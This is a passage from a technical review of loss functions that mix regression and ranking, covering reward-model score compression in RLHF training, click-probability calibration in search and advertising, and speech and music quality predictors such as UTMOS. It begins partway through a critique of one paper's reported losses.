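- RankNet's final loss of 0.110, read as an average over pairs, requires an average gap of at least 2.15, five times the whole reported range of its scores.
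- ListNet's loss cannot fall below 1.48 for five ratings between 0 and 1, yet its reported value is 0.13.
- The paper gives the ratings a standard deviation of 0.481, while the printed ranges imply about 0.27. With the lower figure, the ratio would be 0.16 for squared error and 1.5 for ListNet.

Perhaps the code rescales scores or ratings in a step the paper doesn't describe. The ordering of the losses may well hold, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

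The Bradley–Terry scorer suggests that a contrastive term may not prevent compression by itself. Its scores spanned only 0.16, so it gave the preferred explanation at most a 54% chance of winning. Further training with the Bradley–Terry loss would widen that gap, so this too looks like unfinished training. RankNet applies the same formula to more pairs and had nearly three times the ratio, which suggests that the choice of pairs and the training settings mattered at least as much as the formula.

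Bailleux and colleagues did not try a combined loss, though they list hybrids as future work. Squared error and Bradley–Terry each produced a narrow range of scores when used alone, so it is far from clear that their sum would have done better under the same settings.

### How compression slowed the policy

The scorers then served as reward models for training GPT-2 medium, a small language model with 355 million parameters. Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. With the regression scorer, training never converged, and the resulting explanations averaged 2.9 out of 5 for quality, with errors in 34% of them. With the Bradley–Terry scorer, training converged after 3,200 steps, and the explanations averaged 3.2, with errors in 18%. With the ListNet scorer, it converged after 1,000 steps, and the explanations averaged 4.1, with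 errors in 9%.

A policy update raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, roughly the average reward for that prompt, so nearly equal rewards produce tiny updates. Razin and colleagues show that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

Their lower bound on training time has an exponent of $-2/3$ when written in terms of spread instead of variance. The table scales ListNet's reference value of 1,000 steps by that rule, using the ratio of 0.847.

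| Loss | Separation ratio | Steps reported | Steps by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 0.847 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.523 | 1,400 | 1,380 |
| RankNet | 0.341 | 1,800 | 1,830 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| Squared error | 0.089 | No convergence | 4,490 |

The agreement is closer than the theorem would lead us to expect, since a lower bound doesn't predict actual times. The scorers with wider spreads also ordered explanations better, so the two effects can't be separated in these runs. The ratios are also based on the spread on the template explanations, but the policy learns from the spread on its own answers. If the rule holds, the regression run may have been too short. The paper gives the length of its PPO runs as 3,000 steps, which also conflicts with the 3,200 for Bradley–Terry.

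More training steps wouldn't have helped much in any case, because the KL penalty had a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards. In the guitar example, the regression scorer separates gold from nonsense by 0.03, so a fully trained policy would raise the odds of gold over nonsense by a factor of only 1.35. ListNet separates them by 0.78, which would raise the odds by a factor of about 2,400.

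### When training normalises the rewards

Multiplying all the scores by one constant would undo much of this harm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size.

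After normalisation, the regression scores for the guitar example become 1.03, 1.03, 0.17, −0.69 and −1.54, and the ListNet scores become 1.42, 0.70, 0.01, −0.72 and −1.41. The two scorers would now train the policy in almost the same way, except that the regression scorer still gives gold and good the same score. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance guarantee larger improvements under GRPO too. This cannot hold when the variance comes from scale alone, because shrinking every reward in a group by the same factor leaves the normalised rewards unchanged.

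Normalisation can't remove noise. Suppose each score contains a random error of about 0.01. That is 4% of the standard deviation of the ListNet scores in this group, but 86% of the standard deviation of the regression scores. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the error along with the signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in the gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. A scorer with a tenth of the standard deviation would therefore have a minimum 100 times as high.

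Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a Bradley–Terry-style reward, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, and on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward is exactly 0 or 1.

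In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that scorers often give nearly equal scores to similar images, and that normalisation then leads the policy to exploit meaningless differences. The problem is worst when all the answers in a group deserve the same reward. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a search model whose reward estimates varied by only about 0.00001 in such groups. GRPO scaled these differences up to the size of real ones, and training failed. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation fixed the problem.

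Using one constant for the whole dataset avoids this problem, but it corrects only uniform compression. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale before training, and variance still mattered. They built a perfectly accurate but low-variance scorer by dividing the true rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with it than with scorers that ordered at most 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Across the scorers, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one epoch, but at only 0.26 to 0.41 in four repeats with a smaller policy.

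They also ran GRPO with four public reward models and three starting policies. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own reward, but never the largest rise in the true reward. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers.

Bailleux and colleagues call their PPO advantages normalised, but the formula they print only subtracts a baseline. They don't report a repeat run with the regression scores multiplied by ten, which would show how much of the failure came from scale and how much from the 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

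## Search and advertising: when ranking and regression pull apart

Advertising engineers were combining ranking and regression losses years before anyone trained a reward model for a language model, because poor click predictions can lose a platform money. A platform that charges per click ranks ads by the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 on an ad with a 1% chance of a click, and another bids $0.50 on an ad with a 5% chance. The expected revenue is 2 cents for the first ad and 2.5 cents for the second, so the platform should show the second. A model that predicts chances of 2% and 4% still puts them in the right order, but the expected revenue becomes 4 cents and 2 cents, so the platform shows the first ad instead.

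Predictions that match actual click rates are called calibrated. To get them, engineers usually train on cross-entropy, also called log loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{click}} = -y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. On average it is lowest when $\sigma(s)$ equals the true click probability, so it does the job that pointwise regression does for ratings. Ranking losses often order items better, but *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022) points out that the resulting scores no longer correspond to click probabilities.

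### The weighted sum

In 2010 D. Sculley of Google proposed minimising both losses at once, a method known as combined regression and ranking:

$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{reg}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathrm{rank}},$$

plus a penalty on large weights. The ranking term averages a loss on the score gap over all pairs of items that belong to the same query and have different labels.

The number of such pairs can be very large. *Large Scale Learning to Rank* (Sculley, 2009) had already addressed this by sampling pairs instead of listing them all. At each training step, the program draws one pair by picking a query, then two different labels, then an item with each label. It was tested on a collection of 781,265 news articles, of which 0.2% belonged to the topic of interest, giving about 1.2 billion pairs. Training took 0.2 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for an earlier program designed for the same task,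 and both reached an AUC of 0.9992. AUC is the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, so here it is the same as pairwise accuracy.

The combined method also chooses the loss at random for each step. With probability $\alpha$, it uses the regression loss on a single item, and otherwise it uses the ranking loss on a pair. On average, the steps follow the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses.

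Sculley tested the method on tasks that included click prediction for ads, and it often did as well as the better of the two single losses on each measure. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) reports in its summary of these results that AUC was generally no worse than with the ranking loss alone, and that regression was better in some cases. The regression gains came with rare events and skewed data.

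In *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why adding a ranking loss can improve click prediction. If the predicted click probability is 2%, the slope of the cross-entropy is 0.02 for an ad nobody clicked and 0.98 in magnitude for an ad somebody clicked. A pairwise ranking loss gives the unclicked ads larger slopes, which speeds up learning from them.

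To test this, they added RankNet to cross-entropy on Criteo, a public dataset of ad clicks, and gave clicks less weight to simulate a lower click rate. The combined loss lowered cross-entropy on both training and held-out data, so it must have helped the optimisation and not just reduced overfitting. As the effective click rate fell from 17% to 3.3%, the improvement in cross-entropy grew from 0.045% to 0.168%. Improvements this small still matter to ad platforms. In a live test on the WeChat Moments feed, the combined loss raised the value of goods sold by 0.70%.

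The experiments are more convincing than the explanation. Small gradients on individual unclicked ads don't by themselves show that the model is learning too little from them. At a 2% click rate there are 49 unclicked ads for every clicked one, so their gradients add up to the same size as the clicked ad's.

### Two losses with different targets

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, make the main objection to such sums. The two terms may be lowest at different scores, in which case their sum is a compromise that suits neither. Their example is a sum of cross-entropy and a listwise loss:

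$$L_{\mathrm{list}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_i y_i \log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad C=\sum_j y_j.$$

This is a version of ListNet that divides each label by the total instead of applying a softmax to the labels.

Suppose a search page shows two videos. Of the people who see it, 60% click the first, 20% click the second and the rest click neither. Cross-entropy is lowest when the scores are $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ and $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, a gap of $\log 6$, or 1.79. The listwise loss depends only on how the clicks divide between the videos, 75% to 25%, so it is lowest at a gap of $\log 3$, or 1.10. No pair of scores minimizes both losses. With equal weights, their sum is lowest when the model predicts click rates of 56% and 24%.

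How much this matters depends on the click rates. Regression sets the gap to the difference in log-odds, while the listwise loss sets it to the difference in log-probabilities. For click probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, the two targets differ by

$$\log\frac{1-P_2}{1-P_1}.$$

That is 0.69 for the two videos, but only 0.01 for two ads with click rates of 2% and 1%. The objection is therefore serious for search results that people click often, but nearly irrelevant for most ads.

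If the model can give each item any score, the ranking and regression losses both order the items on a page by click probability, and so does their sum. The conflict between them therefore does little harm to the order, but it does harm calibration. Because the distortion varies from page to page, it also makes scores less reliable for comparing items on different pages.

### A listwise loss that agrees with regression

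Bai and colleagues remove the conflict by replacing the exponential with the sigmoid:

$$L_{\mathrm{compatible}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_i y_i \log\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(s_j)}.$$

Call the fraction inside the logarithm $q_i$. The fractions for a page add up to 1. If $C$ is treated as fixed, the average loss is proportional to the cross-entropy between the true click shares, $P_i/\sum_j P_j$, and the predicted shares $q_i$. Cross-entropy between two distributions is lowest when they are equal, so the minimum is at

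$$\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(s_j)} = \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

Regression trains the scores so that $\sigma(s_i) = P_i$, and any scores that achieve this also satisfy the equation above. For the two videos, $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$ is 75%, as required. The reverse doesn't hold, because predictions of 30% and 10% would give the same shares. The new loss therefore still needs the regression term. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) found the new loss poorly calibrated when used alone.

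The proof has a small gap because it treats $C$, the number of clicks on the page, as fixed when it varies. The result is exact if each page gets at most one click, as in the example, or if the code doesn't divide by $C$. If people clicked the two videos independently, the target shares would be 79% and 21% instead of 75% and 25%.

When clicks are independent, pairwise losses agree with regression. The chance that someone clicks only the first video is then $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and the chance that someone clicks only the second is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The odds are 6 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 6$, the same gap regression gives. The agreement holds for any two probabilities. Lin and colleagues pair clicked and unclicked ads from across a training batch, where clicks are roughly independent, so the two losses they add together have almost no conflict.

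Their own reply to Bai and colleagues is that two losses can have different minima and still be compatible, since engineers routinely add a penalty on large weights, and its minimum differs from that of almost any loss. They also show that for any given click or non-click, the slopes of cross-entropy and RankNet have the same sign. This second argument is weaker than it looks. In the video example, the slopes of cross-entropy and the listwise loss never have opposite signs on any single page view, yet their averages differ. At predictions of 60% and 20%, the average slope of the cross-entropy is zero, while the listwise loss still pushes the first score down.

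### Benchmarks and YouTube

Bai and colleagues compared the losses on three public search datasets, after reducing the relevance grades to relevant or not relevant. Each cell below gives NDCG for the top ten results (higher is better), then log loss (lower is better).

| Training | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression only | 0.463 / 0.600 | 0.685 / 0.430 | 0.656 / 0.061 |
| Listwise only | 0.458 / 23.8 | 0.699 / 16.0 | 0.684 / 60.6 |
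| Listwise, then Platt scaling | 0.458 / 0.610 | 0.699 / 0.504 | 0.684 / 0.063 |
| Standard sum | 0.467 / 0.624 | 0.701 / 0.463 | 0.686 / 0.064 |
| Compatible sum | 0.468 / 0.603 | 0.705 / 0.419 | 0.690 / 0.063 |

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to the trained model's scores so that their sigmoid matches the labels. This removes nearly all of the increase in log loss without changing the ranking.

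The standard sum ranked better than the listwise loss alone on all three datasets, so adding regression did not hurt ranking here. The compatible sum did better than the standard sum on both measures, though by at most 0.004 in NDCG. Comparing the other models' log losses with regression's is not quite fair, because Bai and colleagues chose the regression model by its log loss and the others by their NDCG.

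On YouTube Search, the existing model used regression only. Adding the standard listwise loss with a weight of 0.001 raised NDCG by 0.15%, but it also raised log loss by 0.13%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well the model picks out clicked items across all searches, fell by 0.37%. With the compatible loss, NDCG rose by 0.13%, log loss rose by 0.03% and the area rose by 0.22%. This fits the calculation above, since the standard loss ordered each page slightly better than the compatible one but made the click predictions worse.

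In a live test with millions of users, the compatible sum raised the click rate from search by 0.66% and cut the share of abandoned searches by 0.31%, and YouTube adopted it. Bai and colleagues ruled out the standard sum for production because of its click predictions.

Lin and colleagues later tested all three kinds of sum on Criteo with an effective click rate of 3.3%. Regression alone had a cross-entropy of 0.12152. The standard listwise sum left it unchanged, the compatible sum lowered it to 0.12141, and the pairwise sum lowered it to 0.12131 and also had the best AUC. The differences are very small and come from one dataset, but the pairwise sum doing best is what one would expect if its two losses didn't conflict. The compatible sum hasn't become standard practice either. *OneRank* (2026), a recommendation model, uses a plain weighted sum of a softmax listwise loss and cross-entropy.

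### Order first, scale afterwards

Another way to avoid the conflict is to train the model only to rank, then convert its scores to the right scale. The usual tool for the conversion is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve with the lowest squared error.

Suppose a scorer sorts five answers from worst to best, and their ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The ratings 3 and 2 are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 2.5. It does the same with 5 and 4. The converted scores are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5, which match the ratings on average but contain ties. Engineers can break the ties with the original scores, and they usually score new items by interpolating between the fitted points.

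Menon and colleagues proved that if a scorer's order is the best possible, a calibrated version of its scores must equal the true probabilities. They then compared ranking followed by isotonic regression with Sculley's weighted sum. On a text classification task, the two-stage method had a squared error of 0.0419, against 0.0557 for the weighted sum. But ordinary logistic regression followed by isotonic regression had an error of 0.0423, so nearly all of the gain came from the isotonic regression. They did not apply isotonic regression to the weighted sum, which might have done just as well with it. On hospital records, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.0460 and 0.0461.

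*CAIRO* (Vanhems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from clicks to labels on any numerical scale, which brings it closer to ratings. Numerical labels raise a problem that clicks don't. Suppose everyone rates answer A at 3, while 60% of people rate answer B at 2 and 40% rate it at 5. B has the higher average, 3.2, but A wins 60% of comparisons. A pairwise loss that counts every comparison equally puts A first, and applying a rising curve to the scores can't then put B above A.

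Vanhems and colleagues prove that weighting each pair by its rated gap solves this. In the example, B's wins have a total weight of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ and A's have $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, so B comes first. The proof covers the loss that counts misordered pairs, but training has to use a smooth approximation of that loss.

In the simulations, the benefit of ranking first depended on the noise. With occasional extreme values, RankNet followed by isotonic regression had a typical error of 1.42, compared with 1.88 for the same network trained on squared error. With bell-shaped noise, the network trained on squared error did better, at 1.00 against 1.09. A five-point scale can't produce extreme outliers, so the result for bell-shaped noise is probably the better guide for ratings.

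Their results on real data look more impressive than they should. On a dataset of car fuel economy, the two-stage method's error was 3.2 miles per gallon, compared with 12.3 for the squared-error network. Predicting the average for every car would give an error of about 8, so the squared-error network had failed to train, much like the regression scorer for explanations. Vanhems and colleagues also criticise weighted sums because these aren't guaranteed to recover the true values, but the compatible sum has that guarantee for clicks, and they didn't test any weighted sums.

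### Using only the ranks

eBay had a pairwise model that ordered items well within a search, but its scores meant different things in different searches. The same score could go with very different chances of a sale. Over a whole test set its AUC was more than 10% below that of the pointwise model, so a single isotonic curve for all searches would have been useless. Hallman (2026), in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, describes a simpler solution that keeps the pairwise model's ranks and throws away its scores:

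$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\mathrm{final}}) = \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(p_{\mathrm{init}}) + \beta_r.$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the pointwise model's calibrated probability of a sale, logit means log-odds, and $\beta_r$ is a learned correction for the item that the pairwise model ranks in position $r$. All positions from 20 onward share one correction. Using the pairwise model's ranks instead of its scores makes the system easier to maintain, because the ranks change much less when engineers retrain that model.

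Offline, the correction raised AUC by only 0.27%, and by one measure the calibration error was about 35% higher than the pointwise model's. The live results were much better. eBay's old system multiplied powers of the two models' scores. Replacing it with an updated pointwise model alone raised ad revenue but worsened the user metrics, and one engagement measure fell by 5.45%. With the rank correction added, the same measure rose by 1.48%, and ad revenue still increased. The two versions ran in separate tests of two and three weeks, so part of the difference may come from timing.

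### From clicks to ratings

The check that Bai and colleagues apply to clicks works for any pair of losses, and it can reveal a cause of score compression. Suppose a developer trains a scorer on ratings of 4 and 2 with squared error plus the click version of the listwise loss. Dividing the ratings by their total gives shares of two thirds and one third, so the listwise loss is lowest at a score gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Squared error is lowest at a gap of 2, so the listwise term would pull the scores together. The ListNet loss used for the explanation scorer doesn't have this problem, because it is lowest when the score gap equals the rating gap.

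A shared minimum is harder to guarantee with preference data. In advertising, one click supplies both the regression label and the order of the pair. Preference datasets may collect ratings and choices separately, and the two can disagree, as when the *HelpSteer2-Preference* annotators preferred one of two responses they had rated equally. The regression term then has a target gap of 0, while the contrastive term pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. No change of formula can make these two targets agree, so the compromise depends on how the terms are weighted.

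The gains on rare events probably don't carry over to ratings either. They come from using cross-entropy on labels that are almost all zero, whereas the gradient of squared error depends only on the size of the error. A scorer trained on yes-or-no labels with very few positives, such as reports of harmful answers, might show similar gains.

Two-stage calibration needs some ratings and a zero point that all prompts share. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide a shared zero point, which is another form of eBay's problem. One remedy is to let the conversion depend on the context, as *MLPlatt* (2026) does for search scores. Even then, isotonic regression is a risky choice for a reward model, because the policy can't learn to prefer one answer over another when both are tied at 2.5. A straight line fitted to the ratings would give those answers different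 scores. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the answers, so neither conversion is worth doing there.

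## Speech and audio quality: a loss on score differences

An ad platform needs accurate probabilities, but researchers comparing synthetic voices mostly need to rank them correctly. They use models such as UTMOS to predict a recording's mean opinion score, which is the average listener rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

Competitions have shaped how researchers train these predictors. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (2022) ranked its teams by system-level Spearman correlation. The organisers averaged the predicted scores and the listeners' ratings over all recordings from each speech system, then compared the two resulting rankings of systems. They reasoned that contests between speech systems are about rankings, although they considered squared error more straightforward for a system still under development. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) kept the same main measure. *MOS-Bench* (2024) also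 prefers rank correlation but computes it over single recordings, because "system" means little when each recording has a different kind of background noise.

Rank correlation also avoids a problem with the ratings, which shift with the listeners and the circumstances of the test, as Yadav, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Partial Rank Similarity Minimization Method for Quality MOS Prediction*. If a new panel rates every recording half a point lower, a previously perfect predictor has a squared error of 0.25, but its rank correlation is still 1.

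### The UTMOS loss

UTMOS was an entry to the 2022 challenge. Its main component is wav2vec 2.0, a network already trained on unlabelled speech, with a recurrent layer and a linear layer on top. The model scores each short frame of a recording and averages the results. Saeki and colleagues trained it on 4,974 English clips with eight ratings each. They included the listener's identity as an input and added an imaginary "mean listener" whose rating for each clip was the average. For a new recording, the model predicts the mean listener's rating.

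The loss has two terms:

$$L = \beta L_{\mathrm{reg}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{con}}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \begin{cases}(s_i-y_i)^2 & \text{if } |s_i-y_i| > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(0,\;|(s_i-s_j)-(y_i-y_j)|-\alpha\big)$$

The first loss is pointwise squared error, except that it is zero for errors up to $\tau$. The second sums their "contrastive" loss on score gaps over every pair of recordings in a batch of 12. They rescale the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and set $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.25$. One point on the listeners' scale becomes 0.5 after rescaling, so $\alpha$ is a full point and $\tau$ is half a point.

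The second term is score-gap regression with a tolerance and with absolute error instead of squared error. Once the error exceeds the tolerance, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 however large the error is, so one unusual rating can't dominate a batch.

Saeki and colleagues argue that the term suits rank correlation because it penalises pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. However, it penalises them only if the predicted score gap is off by more than $\alpha$, and it also penalises some pairs in the right order. For example, if listeners rate one recording one point above another and the model rates it three points above, the loss is 1 point.

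### What the tolerance lets through

Suppose listeners rate five recordings, A to E, at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a collapsed model gives all of them 3. Every predicted gap is 0, so a pair's loss is its rated gap minus one point.

| Rated gap | Number of pairs | Loss per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The total is 10 points, counting each pair once. The four neighbouring pairs contribute nothing, so comparing A with B gives no signal to either. They still move apart, because three pairs pull A up (those with C, D and E) and only two pull B up (those with D and E). The squared error also pulls A up twice as hard as B.

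This help is missing when the recordings in a batch are similar. If listeners rate two recordings 3.8 and 3.4 and the model gives both 3.6, both loss terms are zero. Both are also zero if the model predicts 3.3 and 3.9, which reverses the order. Yadav and colleagues also object that the tolerance allows the loss to be zero when the order is wrong.

The tolerance also allows mild score clustering. A pair's gap error is the difference between the two recordings' errors, so the gap term is zero whenever the largest and smallest errors in a batch are at most one point apart. Scores of 4.5, 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 1.5 for A to E meet that condition, and none is off by more than half a point. The whole UTMOS loss is therefore zero, even though A and B get the same score, as do D and E.

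In this example, $\tau$ is exactly half of $\alpha$, so the gap term is always zero once the regression term is zero for every recording in the batch. The gap term can change how training proceeds, but it doesn't rule out any scores that satisfy the regression term. *SAMOS* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reused the loss with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.25$. With these settings, two errors within $\tau$ can differ by as much as 0.5, which is more than $\alpha$, so the gap term can still be positive after the regression term reaches zero.

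UTMOS has a wide tolerance because individual listeners give whole-number ratings, and one listener's 4 may be another's 3. When Saeki and colleagues removed the listener information, they also cut both tolerances to 0.1.

### Training on the gap term alone

Saeki and colleagues trained the model with each term removed, averaging five runs. The challenge also had a Mandarin track with only 136 labelled training clips, so Saeki and colleagues added ratings from their own listening test. SSL-MOS is the challenge's baseline, a simpler model built on the same kind of pretrained network.

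| Training | English: squared error | English: system rank correlation | Mandarin: squared error | Mandarin: system rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.276 | 0.925 | 0.378 | 0.972 |
| Regression term only | 0.241 | 0.930 | 0.407 | 0.957 |
| Gap term only | 0.219 | 0.929 | – | – |
| SSL-MOS | 0.380 | 0.918 | 0.676 | 0.964 |

On the English track, the gap term made no useful difference. Each term alone did slightly better than the two together, but this is probably noise, since the same scores minimise both terms. Saeki and colleagues also used rank correlation to decide when to stop training, so the squared errors may have varied considerably between runs. In Mandarin, the gap term raised the rank correlation by 0.015, which suggests that it helps when labels are scarce, though the evidence comes from one small dataset.

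The full UTMOS entry combined 17 such models with 48 simple regressors. It came first on squared error in the English track and third on system rank correlation. The gap term can't explain much of that success. The 48 regressors didn't use it, yet together they reached a rank correlation of 0.885 over single recordings, compared with 0.881 for the neural model with both terms.

The low squared error with the gap term alone is surprising, because a loss on score differences doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores. When Yadav and colleagues trained a similar network on the UTMOS gap term alone, its squared error was 5.87, equivalent to every score being off by about 2.4 points. The difference probably comes from the rescaling of UTMOS's ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. The middle rating on that scale is 0, roughly where an untrained network's outputs lie, so the UTMOS model could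 start at about the right level and stay there. A network trained on ratings from 1 to 5 would start about three points too low.

Yadav and colleagues proposed a gap loss without the tolerance. One version also compares each recording with recordings from earlier batches. They trained the models on the English clips and tested them, without further training, on Mandarin recordings from a different listening test. The correlations below are computed over individual recordings.

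| Training loss | English: squared error | English: rank correlation | Mandarin: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error on each rating | 0.227 | 0.866 | 0.559 |
| UTMOS gap term | 5.870 | 0.866 | 0.684 |
| Gap loss with earlier batches | 12.320 | 0.881 | 0.654 |
| The same plus 0.01 × absolute error | 0.307 | 0.881 | 0.663 |

A regression term with a weight of only 0.01 removed nearly all of the squared error and left the English rank correlation unchanged. In such a hybrid, the gap loss can teach the model both the order and the spread of the scores, and the regression term is needed mainly to set their level. When regression is combined with a Bradley–Terry loss instead, it also has to set the size of the gaps.

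The gap losses did much better than absolute error on Mandarin, but the advantage nearly disappeared on Japanese recordings and on a second English set. Yadav and colleagues attribute the advantage to regression learning the peculiarities of one listening test. That explanation is incomplete because the rated gaps came from the same test. They also conclude that the two losses work against each other on unfamiliar data, but in the version shown above, adding absolute error improved the rank correlation on two of the three unfamiliar datasets.

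In another experiment, they gave correctly ordered pairs a lower weight and, in one run, a weight of zero, so that only tied or misordered pairs counted. Rank correlation on the English test fell only from 0.881 to 0.862, but linear correlation fell from 0.881 to 0.602. The scores mostly kept their order but not their spacing, so a loss that ignores pairs once they are correctly ordered does not guarantee useful gaps between scores.

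### The loss in later systems

Shi and colleagues report that the neural part of UTMOS, without the component that processes phonemes, is now widely used to score synthetic speech. The loss is now also used for sound effects and music.

*SPO-CLAPScore* (Takano and Yoshida, 2026) predicts how well a sound matches a text description. Four listeners rated each sound from 0 to 10. Before training, Takano and Yoshida standardise each rating by subtracting the listener's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A 6 therefore becomes negative if the listener averages 7 and positive if the listener averages 4. This matters for any loss on score differences, because the difference between two sounds' raw ratings may only reflect who rated them.

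Their loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{reg}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{con}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is ordinary squared error and $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is the UTMOS gap term. Both compare the standardised ratings with predictions standardised by the average and spread of the whole training set. In a test on a single model, standardising each listener's ratings cut the squared error from 6.71 to 3.26.

The system came sixth in its challenge, with a rank correlation of 0.6142 against 0.3345 for the baseline. But only six of its 18 models used the gap term. Six others, trained on squared error alone and without removing inconsistent listeners, reached 0.6118 by themselves. So the gap term can't have added much here, and Takano and Yoshida don't report a test that isolates its effect.

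Lin, Chen and Lee (2025), in *MMMOS*, give a broader comparison. Their system rates speech, music and other sounds on four qualities, such as technical quality and enjoyment. They trained it with four losses, using the same four network designs for each:

- The gap term alone.
- The UTMOS loss, with a weight of 0.5 on the gap term.
- The concordance loss, which penalises differences in mean and spread between predictions and ratings, as well as low correlation.
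- The Dual Criterion Quality loss, which Yuan and Wang proposed for image quality in 2024. It adds two terms over all pairs in a batch. The deviation term penalises a mismatch between predicted and rated gaps, and the ranking term penalises any pair in the wrong order.

The Dual Criterion Quality loss is the only one of the four with a separate term for order. This term penalizes even a small reversal between two similar recordings, which addresses the weakness in UTMOS. However, neither of the loss's terms determines the overall level of the scores.

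The table averages the results over the four designs. The development set consists of natural recordings, and the test set consists of unfamiliar synthetic audio.

| Loss | Development: squared error | Development: rank correlation | Test: system rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap term alone | 0.385 | 0.831 | 0.907 |
| UTMOS | 0.360 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| Concordance | 0.376 | 0.833 | 0.895 |
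| Dual Criterion Quality | 0.487 | 0.830 | 0.908 |

Lin, Chen and Lee conclude that the UTMOS loss generalises poorly and that the gap term and the Dual Criterion Quality loss generalise better, but the evidence is weak. The averages on the test set differ by at most 0.013, while the results for the UTMOS loss alone range from 0.872 to 0.920 depending on the design. The 0.920 is the best result of any loss. The Dual Criterion Quality loss has the highest squared error on the development set, as expected of a loss with no anchor. The gap term alone has no anchor either, yet its error is close to that of the UTMOS loss, so the code may standardise the ratings or fix the level in some other way.

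The clearest gains come from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSEMOS*. Their model scores computer-generated music for overall impression and for how well it matches a text prompt. For a batch of $N$ clips, the loss is

$$L = \frac{0.5}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(0,\,|(y_i-y_j)-(s_i-s_j)|-0.2\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the absolute error $|y_i-s_i|$ if that exceeds 0.3, and zero otherwise. The gap term has the same weight, 0.5, as in UTMOS, but here it is an average over pairs. The UTMOS formula sums over them, so equal weights don't mean equal influence. The tolerance on gaps is also less than twice the tolerance on single scores, so the gap term imposes a stricter condition than the regression term.

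| Training loss | Impression: squared error | Impression: system rank correlation | Text match: squared error | Text match: system rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.260 | 0.977 | 0.392 | 0.940 |
| Ordinary absolute error | 0.268 | 0.965 | 0.464 | 0.920 |
| Regression term only | – | 0.867 | – | 0.888 |
| Gap term only | 7.887 | 0.963 | 12.50 | 0.938 |

A model trained with the gap term alone again ranks systems well, but the overall level of its scores is arbitrary. Yang and colleagues take the results to show that both terms are necessary, but the regression term is a poor baseline because it ignores errors below 0.3, and ordinary absolute error, with no such tolerance, ranks systems far better. The tolerance may cause the poor ranking, since errors of up to 0.3 can remain, and averaging over a system's clips doesn't remove them if they are all in the same direction.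 If so, part of the gap term's benefit comes from offsetting the effect of the tolerance.

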